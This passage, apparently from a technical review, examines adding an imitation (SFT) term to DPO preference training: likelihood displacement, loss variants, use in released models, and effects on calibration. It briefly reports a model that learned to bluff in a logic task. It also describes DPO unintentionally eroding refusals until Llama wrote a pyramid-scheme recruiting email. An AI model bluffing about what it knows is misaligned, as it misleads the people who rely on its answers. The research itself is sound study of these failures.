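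They also found that instruct models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. Moving the same answer from the user's turn to the model's turn raised confidence by 0.16 to 0.27 on average, depending on the measure, and GPT-5.2 showed the same bias. When the answers appeared as the models' own, their confidence in a question's four options, which should add up to 100%, totaled between 198% and 315%. Presenting the answer as the user's lowers confidence without any retraining, so anyone comparing calibration before and after training needs to keep the speaker the same.

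Rescaling the numbers would not recover all the lost information. Huang and colleagues also estimated uncertainty by sampling ten answers and measuring how much they differed in meaning. This separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51, close to chance, in instruct models. The instruct models repeated 68% of their confident errors when resampled.

The model still seems to hold information about which answers are right. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Mistral-7B's activations to tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.781 before DPO and 0.786 after ten epochs, measured three-quarters of the way through the network. Bottman and Oblomkov found the same in a logic task, where a classifier fitted before reinforcement learning could still read the truth from a model that had learned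 to bluff.

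## How the imitation term changes what the model learns

Preference training seems to change which answers a model gives more than what information it holds. The effect of an imitation term therefore depends on which answers gain probability and which lose it. DPO alone does not fully determine this, because its loss depends only on the margin $\Delta_\theta$ between the preferred and rejected responses. For example, doubling the preferred response's probability while leaving the rejected one's unchanged widens the margin by $\log 2$. Halving the preferred response's probability and quartering the rejected one's also widens it by $\log 2$, so the loss is the same in both cases.

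### An unseen answer can gain the most

Liu and colleagues show where the lost probability can go, using an example with no prompt and only three possible answers, a, b and c. The training data are a single comparison, in which a was preferred to b.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probability in the reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| One solution of DPO | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
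| Solution of DPO plus imitation of a | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The reference model gives a and b the same probability, so it cancels out of the margin and the DPO loss becomes

$$\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The preference loss reaches its minimum of zero when b has no probability, as long as a has some. A model that splits its answers evenly between a and c therefore has the same loss as one that always answers a, even though c is the worst of the three answers. The loss doesn't stop c from gaining probability, because nobody compared c with anything.

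A real training run stops before the probability of b reaches zero, but once that probability is very small, raising the probability of a barely lowers the DPO loss. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the probability of b has fallen to one in ten billion. Raising the probability of a from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the DPO loss only from 0.102 to 0.096. With an imitation weight of 0.2, the same change lowers the added term $-\lambda\log\pi(a)$ from 0.139 to 0.021, a drop about twenty times as large. For any positive $\lambda$, the combined loss is minimized only when the model always answers a.

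That fixes the problem with c, but it makes the model more certain than the data justify. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.5 means a rater would choose b over a 38% of the time. If this one comparison had gone the other way, the combined loss would have given b a probability of 1.

### Why the preferred response loses probability

The example shows that DPO permits the preferred response to become less probable, but not why training would make it so. The reason is that both responses depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes the rejected response less probable can take the preferred one down with it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, coined the name likelihood displacement for this and worked out when it happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities, meaning the directions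 in parameter space that raise each one fastest. For very small training steps on a single pair, their analysis gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta_\theta)\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big) + \lambda\,\|g_w\|^2$$

The first part comes from DPO and is negative when the inner product of the two gradients, $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$, is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. The second part comes from the imitation term and is never negative.

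Suppose the overlap is three times $\|g_w\|^2$. At the start of training with $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's part is multiplied by 0.05, so it contributes $-0.1\,\|g_w\|^2$, and any imitation weight above 0.1 keeps the preferred response's probability from falling. Later, when $\beta\Delta_\theta$ has reached 3, a weight of about 0.01 would be enough. A fixed weight large enough at the start is therefore much larger than necessary by the end.

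The overlap tends to be large when the two responses are similar. Razin and colleagues measure similarity with hidden embeddings, the vectors that the network computes from the text so far and uses to predict the next token. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the preferred and the rejected response, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

CHES stands for "centered hidden embedding similarity". The researchers sorted pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by this score and ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one. Displacement therefore depends partly on the data, so a developer can look for pairs likely to cause it before training.

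The probability that a preferred answer loses during training can go to answers that mean the opposite. In one set of experiments, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes". When they trained it to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and words such as "No" and "Never" became more likely. In OLMo-1B, a smaller open model, training to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

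### What adding imitation did to refusals

The same thing happened with realistic responses. Razin and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and used DPO to try to make it refuse more. They sampled two responses from the model for each of several hundred unsafe prompts, and always labeled a refusal as preferred over a response that complied. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so they used a reward model to choose the preferred one. After one epoch, the refusal rate on the training prompts had dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. In Gemma-2B-IT it dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%. Before training, Llama had twice refused to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training.

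The researchers then tried three remedies: adding an imitation term on the preferred responses, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores (adjusted for length), and replacing the data with human-labeled pairs of one refusal and one compliant response. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses.

| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2B-IT |
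|---|---|---|
| DPO | −48.1 | −59.2 |
| DPO plus imitation term | +28.6 | +20.2 |
| DPO on the least similar 5% of pairs | −27.7 | −45.7 |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs | +24.9 | +54.6 |

The imitation term turned a large fall in the preferred responses' probability into a rise and prevented the drop in refusals. Filtering the data raised the refusal rate further, even though the preferred responses continued to lose probability. For Llama, their log-probability fell by 27.7 on average, which makes a response about a trillion times less probable, so the probability must have gone largely to other refusals. The comparison gave the imitation term an advantage, because the researchers tried weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and kept the one that produced the most refusals on the training prompts.

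The probability of the preferred response is a poor measure of success by itself, because a true answer can lose probability to other wordings of the same answer without any harm to the user. *AIPO* (2024), which studies repeated rounds of preference training, reports that performance improved while the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses both fell. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general instruction following. Their refusal experiment used the largest learning rate at which training stayed stable, so an ordinary run may show a smaller effect.

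The experiment didn't test factual questions, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject. Suppose both answers in a pair correctly say that cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis, and the rater prefers the better-written one. As with a pair of refusals, DPO could move probability from both answers to the claim that knuckle cracking does cause arthritis. An imitation term on the preferred answer would counteract that shift.

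### Why imitation alone is not enough

Training only by imitation avoids DPO's risk of lowering the probability of the preferred response, but it also raises the probability of responses that resemble the demonstration. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The rejected responses also rose in probability, although the model never trained on them. The SFT loss contains no penalty for any particular wrong response, and the two responses in a pair share a topic, a style and many words. For example, "Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis" is worded almost the same as the false version, so most of what a model learns from imitating it would also make the false version more likely.

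*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) found the same on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, where the preferred response is a worked solution with the right final answer. SFT on the preferred solutions made the rejected ones almost as probable. DPO without an imitation term separated the two but made the preferred solutions less probable, especially when the model had already been trained on them with SFT. Earlier SFT therefore didn't replace the imitation term during preference training. When the two losses are combined, the DPO loss separates the responses and the imitation term keeps the preferred one probable.

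The theory in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) predicts that DPO approximates SFT on the preferred responses when those responses are fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model. This is plausible because, by a standard identity, the gradients of a model's log-probabilities average to zero over responses sampled from that model. As long as DPO gives every pair about the same weight, the part of its gradient that lowers the probability of rejected responses therefore cancels out on average. The rest of the gradient imitates the preferred responses, with a weight of $\beta/2$ at the start of training, and an explicit imitation term would increase that weight.

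### From a worst-case reward to an imitation loss

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the imitation term. Preference data contain little information about answers that nobody compared, so a reward model can overrate them. Training then moves the language model towards the overrated answers, a problem called overoptimization. One defense is pessimism, which means training the model to do well even under the least favorable reward that still fits the comparisons reasonably well. Liu and colleagues show that this pessimism takes the form of an ordinary SFT loss.

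Imagine an adversary who chooses the reward function $r$ after seeing the model. The developer then looks for the model $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0) - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]\big] + \mathcal{L}_R(r)\Big\}$$

Here $y$ is an answer from the model in training and $y_0$ is an answer from a baseline, such as the preferred responses in the dataset. $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the reward model's loss on the comparisons, which stops the adversary from choosing a reward that contradicts them. $\eta$ sets how much weight the adversary gives to lowering the model's reward rather than fitting the data. Subtracting the baseline's reward is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards.

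In the three-answer example, with $a$ as the baseline, the adversary can give $c$ the lowest reward the class of reward functions allows without changing $\mathcal{L}_R$, because $c$ appears in no comparison. Any probability the model puts on $c$ therefore greatly lowers its reward relative to the baseline's. If the model always answers $a$, its reward equals the baseline's whatever reward function the adversary chooses.

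The derivation takes three steps. Under certain conditions on the class of reward functions, one can exchange the maximum and the minimum, so that the adversary moves first and the model responds. For a fixed reward, the best response is then the exact solution of RLHF, with its rescaling factor $Z_r(x)$. The value of the reward minus the KL penalty at that solution is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$, which leaves

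$$\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x) - r(x,y_0)\big] + \mathcal{L}_R(r)\Big\}$$

The last step is DPO's substitution, which writes the reward $r(x,y_0)$ in terms of its optimal model $\pi_r$. That expression contains its own $\beta\log Z_r(x)$, which cancels the one above. The reference model's probability of $y_0$ is a constant, so it drops out too, and $\mathcal{L}_R$ becomes the DPO loss. With the model in training in place of $\pi_r$, the result is

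$$\min_{\theta}\;\Big\{\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)\Big\}$$

This is DPO plus imitation of the baseline's answers, with $\lambda = \eta\beta$. Choosing which text to imitate therefore also determines which answers count as safe. If the baseline's answers contain false claims, the pessimism discourages the model from departing from those claims.

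### What the theorem guarantees

The accompanying theorem compares the trained model $\hat\pi$ with any other model $\pi$ the developer might have wanted. Let $J$ be a model's average human reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall satisfies

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^{R})^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota + 4\,\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]}{4\sqrt{N}}$$

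$N$ is the number of comparisons and $R$ is the highest possible reward. The factor $\iota$ grows with the variety of reward functions considered and with the level of certainty required. $C$ measures coverage. It is large when a reward function could fit the comparisons well and still be badly wrong about how much better or worse the answers of $\pi$ are than the baseline's. The theorem requires $C$ to be finite, in which case quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound.

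The bound describes how fast the shortfall shrinks, but it is far too loose to predict the result of a real run. With $R = 5$ and both $C$ and $\iota$ set to a generous 1, guaranteeing a shortfall below 1 takes about 750 million comparisons. UltraFeedback, which Liu and colleagues used in their experiments, has about 60,000 prompts. The theorem also assumes an exact solution of the optimization problem, which gradient descent on a neural network may not find.

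The theory of Liu and colleagues also prescribes a different weight from the one used in practice. It sets $\eta$ and $\beta$ each proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ and imitation has less influence as the number of comparisons grows. In their experiments, they chose $\eta = 0.005$ by testing on held-out data. If $\beta$ were 0.1, their formula would make $\lambda$ only 0.0005.

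The theorem doesn't involve truth. The reward that defines $J$ is the hidden score behind the raters' choices in the Bradley–Terry model, so if raters on the whole reward a false claim, the best model by this standard makes that claim. The imitation term provably reduces the harm from having too few comparisons. More comparisons by the same raters would also reduce that harm, but neither method corrects a false belief that the raters share.

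The coverage condition also matters for honesty. In the three-answer example, c is a bad answer, but the adversary treats it as bad only because it is absent from the data. If c were "I don't know" and the preference data contained no abstentions, pessimism would still take probability away from c. The theorem would give no guarantee relative to a model that abstains, because $C$ would be infinite for that model. A developer who wants abstention has to include it in both the comparisons and the imitated text.

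### A fading weight and a constant one

The total loss with imitation of preferred responses has the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta_\theta) + \lambda\big)\,g_w \;-\; \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta_\theta)\,g_l\Big]$$

DPO pushes the preferred response's probability up and the rejected response's probability down with equal weight. Changing $\beta$ rescales that update without changing its direction for a given pair. The imitation term changes the direction because it adds weight only to the preferred response. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that DPO's weight shrinks as the model learns the pair, while the imitation term's weight, $\lambda$, stays where the developer set it.

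With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's weight starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.005 when $\beta\Delta_\theta$ reaches 3. A $\beta\Delta_\theta$ of 3 corresponds to a log-probability margin of 30, which is only 0.3 per token if the responses are 100 tokens long.

How $\lambda$ compares with this depends on whether the implementation sums or averages the imitation term's log-probabilities over tokens. DPO sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response. Some implementations of the imitation term do the same, so $\lambda = 0.2$ applies a weight of 0.2 to every token. Others take the average, as in the formulas in *AIPO* and in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). For a 100-token response, the same $\lambda$ then applies a weight of only 0.002 per token.

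| $\beta\Delta_\theta$ | DPO's weight | Imitation relative to DPO, summed | Imitation relative to DPO, averaged over 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 4 times | 0.04 times |
| 1 | 0.027 | 7 times | 0.07 times |
| 3 | 0.005 | 42 times | 0.4 times |
| 5 | 0.0007 | 300 times | 3 times |

In the summed version, the imitation term dominates the update to the preferred response from the first step. In the averaged version, it is a small correction until the model has learned the pair well, and it dominates only when $\beta\Delta_\theta$ exceeds about 3.9. One therefore needs to know which version a recipe used to interpret its coefficient.

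Averaging also makes the term's weight on each token depend on the length of the answer. At $\lambda = 0.2$, each token gets a weight of 0.067 in a three-token answer to a trivia question and 0.0002 in a 1,000-token essay. If the training data mix the two, the model imitates each token of a short factual answer far more strongly than each token of a claim inside a long one.

Cho and colleagues worry that the imitation term can dominate training. For the common setting of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$ with a summed imitation term, they estimate that imitation contributes at least ten times as much as DPO to the preferred response's gradient, and 20 times as much at the start of training. They also plotted the loss for a pair of responses with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. With $\lambda$ at 0.01 or 0.1, the loss surface looked much like DPO's. At 1, it favored a high probability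 for the preferred response, and at 10, imitation dominated so heavily that they expect the model to drift far from the reference. Because they plotted a formula for single probabilities and did not train models, the plots don't show how $\lambda = 1$ would affect long responses. The drift also depends on the text, since imitating answers that the reference model would have written changes the model very little.

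Even with a constant weight, the SFT loss pushes harder on less probable tokens. The push is nine times stronger on a token at probability 0.1 than on one at 0.9, so imitation slows as the model learns to reproduce the text. DPO's push fades once the margin between the preferred and rejected responses is wide, even if the preferred response is still improbable. The imitation term then drives further increases in the preferred response's probability.

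The term also does nothing directly to limit how far the rejected response falls, because the weight on $g_l$ is the same with or without it. Cho and colleagues propose a loss that does set a limit, by replacing the rejected response's probability with a mixture of the trained and reference models, $\mu\,\pi_\theta + (1-\mu)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Divided by the reference probability, this mixture becomes $\mu\,\rho_\theta + 1 - \mu$, so the loss is

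$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \log\big(\mu\,\rho_\theta(x,y_l) + 1 - \mu\big)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The mixture can't fall below $(1-\mu)$ times the reference probability, so past a certain point the loss can fall only if the preferred response becomes more likely. For a single pair, even without an imitation term, the preferred response keeps at least $(1-\mu)$ of its original probability as long as each training step lowers the loss.

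### The main variants

The pretraining updates that Ouyang and colleagues mixed into InstructGPT's PPO training were an early form of the term. With $z$ for a piece of pretraining text, the objective was

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here the model imitates documents rather than answers, with imitation weight $\gamma$. Pretraining text covers far more facts than any set of preference pairs, so imitating it can protect abilities that the preference data never exercise. But the text also contains popular misconceptions.

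Most later work uses "DPO+NLL" (for negative log-likelihood) to mean $\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}$ with DPO as the preference loss and the preferred responses as the text to imitate. Liu and colleagues call their method RPO, and *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* uses the same combination in repeated rounds. Each round samples new solutions from the model and checks their final answers, so the model imitates only those of its own solutions that reached the correct answer.

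DPO-Positive takes a more limited approach. It penalizes the preferred response only when its probability drops below the reference model's:

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Delta_\theta - \kappa\,\max\big(0,\,-\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

In DPO-Positive, $\kappa$ controls the strength of the penalty. When the preferred response is above its reference probability, the penalty is zero and the loss is plain DPO. Since the penalty is inside the sigmoid, it also fades as the loss on the pair gets small. Cho and colleagues object that the loss can still reach its minimum by removing the rejected response alone. In the three-answer example, answer a could stay at its original 0.45 without any penalty, leaving 0.55 for answer c. However, the penalty adds no incentive to raise the preferred response above its reference probability, which is an advantage if that response is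 false.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) does away with the reference model and with the separate SFT stage. Hong and colleagues start from the SFT loss and add a comparison:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \kappa\,\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \text{odds}_\theta = \frac{P_\theta}{1-P_\theta}$$

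$P_\theta$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, which largely removes the effect of length. If it is 0.6 for the preferred response and 0.5 for the rejected one, the odds are 1.5 and 1, and the comparison adds $0.51\kappa$ to the loss. Hong and colleagues write $\lambda$ for $\kappa$, which can be confusing because in ORPO it multiplies the comparison, not the imitation. They set it to 0.1 for Mistral-7B, 0.2 for Llama-2-7B and 0.25 for Phi-2, so the coefficient on imitation is ten, five and four times the coefficient on the comparison. ORPO has no reference model, so the imitated text is its only anchor.

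*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), or CPO, also drops the reference model. It replaces it with a uniform distribution, which gives both responses the same probability and so cancels out. If $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the trained model's log-probabilities for the preferred and the rejected response, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_w - \ell_l)\big) + \lambda\,\ell_w\Big]$$

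*RainbowPO* (2024), which compares many such losses, groups CPO with ORPO because both combine a comparison with an SFT loss and need no reference model. CPO was designed for machine translation, where SFT teaches the model to copy mistakes in the human reference translations. As *InPars+* (2025) describes the method, each training example has a human reference translation, one from a stronger model such as GPT-4, and one from the model being trained, and an automatic metric picks the preferred one. If the metric prefers another translation to the human one, the model doesn't imitate the human one.

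All of these losses apply a single weight to every preferred response, although "preferred" only means better than the alternative. Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025), in *DPL*, let the weight depend on how good the responses are:

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[w_1\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + w_2\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big) + w_3\log\big(1-\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The reward $r_\theta$ is either $\beta$ times the log-odds or $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10, a pair gets the full imitation weight, $w_1 = 1$, if both answers scored at least 7. If both scored below 4, $w_1$ is zero, and the model only learns to avoid the rejected answer. This stops the model from imitating poor answers just because they beat worse ones, but the weights depend on GPT-4's ratings, so a confident falsehood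 that GPT-4 rated 8 can get the full weight.

### Use in released models

Model developers soon adopted the term from research papers. Nath and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3 (2024) among the models whose preference objective included an SFT loss on preferred responses, and *AIPO* cites Llama 3 as a precedent for the same choice. Cho and colleagues also cite the 2024 report by Adler and colleagues on NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B.

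The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes a more recent recipe, used for China Telecom's TeleChat2 models. The developers ran DPO for one epoch with $\beta = 0.1$ and added an imitation term on the preferred responses with a weight of 0.2. They found this term crucial for performance. Following Llama 3, they also left the tokens that mark the end of a response out of the loss. Both responses in a pair end with the same token, so DPO would otherwise try to make it more and less probable at once, a small case of the overlap between responses that causes displacement.

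Tools for preference training now include the imitation term as a standard option. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to combine the DPO and imitation losses in TRL, a popular open-source training library, and its example gives each a weight of 1. With summed log-probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, these equal weights would make imitation 20 times as strong as DPO on the preferred response from the start.

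These sources show that developers used the imitation term in 2024 and 2025 and can still switch it on easily, but they are weak evidence of how common it is among the leading models of late 2026. They justify the term by performance, stability or better reasoning, none of which concerns whether the model's factual claims are true or its confidence in them is warranted.

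## Whether imitation keeps confidence calibrated

Developers adopted the imitation term, an SFT loss, to improve performance and make training steadier. Its supporters can also argue that it protects calibration, because it pulls an overconfident model back towards the frequencies in its training text. A reward, by contrast, is highest when the model always gives the answer that is preferred most often.

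### A loss that penalizes false certainty

Suppose a model has to name the capitals of 100 countries about which it has learned very little. It can identify the largest city in each, and in 70 of the 100 countries that city is the capital, but nothing it has learned separates those 70 from the other 30. To keep the arithmetic simple, each country has only one other candidate. The demonstrations always give the right capital. If the model gives the largest city probability $q$ every time, its average SFT loss is

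$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where the model's confidence equals the share of cases in which it is right. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. This loss and the Brier score are both proper, but a reward of 1 for each right answer is not, as the table shows.

| Probability on the largest city | Average SFT loss | Average reward |
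|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.580 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.660 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.696 |

The reward keeps rising as the model becomes more certain, but the SFT loss more than doubles between 0.70 and 0.99 because the 30 exceptions add much more to it.

DPO is a less obvious case because its loss is also a log-likelihood, but Xie and colleagues point out that it is the likelihood of the raters' choices, not of the answers. Suppose the raters know every capital and always prefer the right one, so that the largest city wins 70 of 100 pairs. The DPO loss is then lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta_\theta) = 0.7$, or $\beta\Delta_\theta = 0.85$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin $\Delta_\theta$ has to be 8.5, so a model that started at 50% ends up giving the largest city a probability of 99.98%, which is far too high even though the raters made no mistakes.

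Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this effect preference collapse. The model gives the winning response a larger share of the two responses' combined probability than the share of raters who chose it. They suggest that the effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is right.

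Adding an imitation term on the preferred answers makes the two losses compete. In this example the total loss is lowest where

$$\beta\,\big(0.7 - \sigma(\beta s)\big) = \lambda\,\big(\sigma(s) - 0.7\big), \qquad s = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The left side is DPO's push towards more certainty, and the right side is the imitation term's pull back towards 70%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the solutions are as follows.

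| Imitation weight $\lambda$ | Final probability on the largest city |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.98% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 78% |
| 1 | 72% |

The argument for the imitation term holds in principle, but only if the term's weight is large enough. These figures assume that the implementation sums log-probabilities over tokens. If it averages them, a weight of 0.2 on a ten-token answer acts like 0.02, and the model's confidence ends up at 99.7%. The figures also assume that training runs until the loss stops falling. A short run of DPO would stop well before confidence reached 99.98%, so the imitation term would have less to correct.

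### From tokens to meanings

The SFT loss applies to tokens, but users care about the answer those tokens express. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" give the same answer, and a model could in principle predict each token well and still be miscalibrated about which city is the capital. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied when calibration carries over from tokens to answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence.

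Their explanation starts from a model that is 70% confident on some set of questions and right on only 60% of them. One could lower its loss by making every wording of its favorite answer less likely whenever its confidence is 70%. In general, let $c_x$ be the model's confidence in its favorite answer to question $x$, and let $\tau$ be any rule that turns a confidence into an adjustment. The adjusted model is

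$$\tilde\pi(z \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi(z \mid x)\,\exp\big(\tau(c_x)\cdot \mathbb{1}[z \text{ expresses the favorite answer}]\big)$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no rule $\tau$ of this kind lowers its average loss on the test questions. In the example, the best adjustment is $\tau(0.7) = -0.44$, which lowers the confidence to 60% and reduces the loss by 0.023 per question. Training on next-token prediction should achieve reductions this simple, and a model is calibrated once none remain.

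The rest of the argument is a conjecture with partial proofs. To apply the adjustment from the first token, a model has to predict the distribution of its answers before writing one. This is plausible when the question asks for a capital city, but not when it requires a long calculation. Consistent with this, in more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, regardless of size. When they reasoned step by step on mathematics problems, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right but made up too small a share of the samples.

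Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one after SFT, and one after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This supports SFT more strongly than the Zephyr models' token probabilities do, because grouping answers by meaning removes the penalty for answering in full sentences. The theory predicts calibration for models trained with the SFT loss alone. It does not cover DPO, even with an added SFT term, because minimizing the sum of the two losses usually doesn't minimize the SFT loss itself.

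### What the match to frequencies leaves out

Minimizing the loss fits the model to the frequencies in the demonstrations, which may differ from those in the world. If the people writing the demonstrations assumed that the largest city is usually the capital and named it in 90 of the 100 cases, the best-fitting model would be 90% confident and right 70% of the time. Xie and colleagues therefore limit their prediction to training data that represent the task. Nakkiran and colleagues similarly expect TruthfulQA to be an exception to their theory, because popular misconceptions are common in the training text but count as wrong on the test. A misconception shared by the raters would also skew the frequencies in the preferred responses.

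Preferred responses are also a selected sample, and selection can distort how often each answer appears even when raters are never wrong. Suppose the largest city is the capital in 70% of countries, and a perfectly calibrated model asked for the capital names the largest city 70% of the time. We sample two answers for each country, and raters pick the correct one if there is one and otherwise the better written. The largest city then wins in 91% of the countries where it is the capital, and in the 49% of other countries where both samples named it. Overall it makes up 78% of the preferred answers. A model that imitates them perfectly becomes 78% confident in the largest city, and repeating the procedure with fresh samples raises this to 85%. Further rounds take it towards 100%.

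The distortion comes from pairs in which both answers are the same. If the developer drops those pairs, the largest city is the preferred answer in exactly 70% of the rest. Dropping them removes some useful comparisons of style, but it restores the right frequencies in the imitated answers.

Training repeatedly on the same data is a more familiar danger. The argument for calibration depends on the 100 countries being interchangeable, but a large model can memorize each one. Most datasets have a single demonstration per prompt, so the model minimizes its loss on a memorized prompt by giving the demonstrated answer 100% confidence. If this carries over to new countries, so that the model gives the largest city 95% confidence when it is right for only 70% of them, the loss on those countries is 0.935, compared with 0.611 for the calibrated model, even as the training loss approaches zero.

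Nakkiran and colleagues think this explains why base models are well calibrated and many image classifiers are not. Developers of language models stop pretraining before the loss on held-out text starts to rise, while developers of classifiers often keep training because accuracy is still improving. Anyone adding an imitation term can do the same check by tracking the log-likelihood of correct answers to held-out questions during training. If it starts to fall, the term is no longer keeping the model calibrated, even if the training loss is low.

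### Three losses on the same questions

Xie and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of SFT with preference training. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and trained separate copies with SFT, GRPO and DPO. The data came from seven tasks, including multiple-choice questions, GSM8K's mathematics problems, and TriviaQA with and without documents. The table shows averages across the tasks.

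| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT cut expected calibration error (ECE) by almost four-fifths and made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. ECE also fell under GRPO and DPO, partly because accuracy rose. But DPO lowered AUROC, so the model's confidence became a worse guide to which answers to check.

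On TriviaQA without documents, the researchers sorted each model's answers by confidence into ten equal groups. After DPO, confidence was mostly close to 0 or 1. The lowest four groups had a confidence of about zero, although 14% to 27% of their answers were right. The sixth group had a confidence of 1.00, but only 62% of its answers were right. After SFT, confidence rose gradually from 0.12 in the lowest group, where 5% of the answers were right, to 0.94 in the highest, where 98% were. Preference training had therefore made low confidence too low and high confidence too high, and SFT corrected both.

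The SFT model helps a system that looks up documents only when the model is unsure, mainly by giving more control over the trade-off between lookups and accuracy. With the original model, raising the confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%, because so few answers had confidence between those values. With the SFT model and a threshold of 0.7, the system looked up 58% of questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain possible from looking up all of them. When the system looked up around 20% of questions, the two models gained about equally (8.3 points for SFT and 7.9 for the original).

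The result depends heavily on what the SFT model imitated. For the mathematics and trivia tasks, confidence came from the model's verdict on its own answer, and the SFT model had imitated thousands of accurate verdicts on its own correct and incorrect answers. For the multiple-choice tasks, it had imitated the correct labels. GRPO and DPO trained on the same judgments, so the comparison between the losses is reasonably fair. But an ordinary imitation term on preferred responses contains no verdicts, and this experiment does not show that imitating answers teaches a model to judge them.

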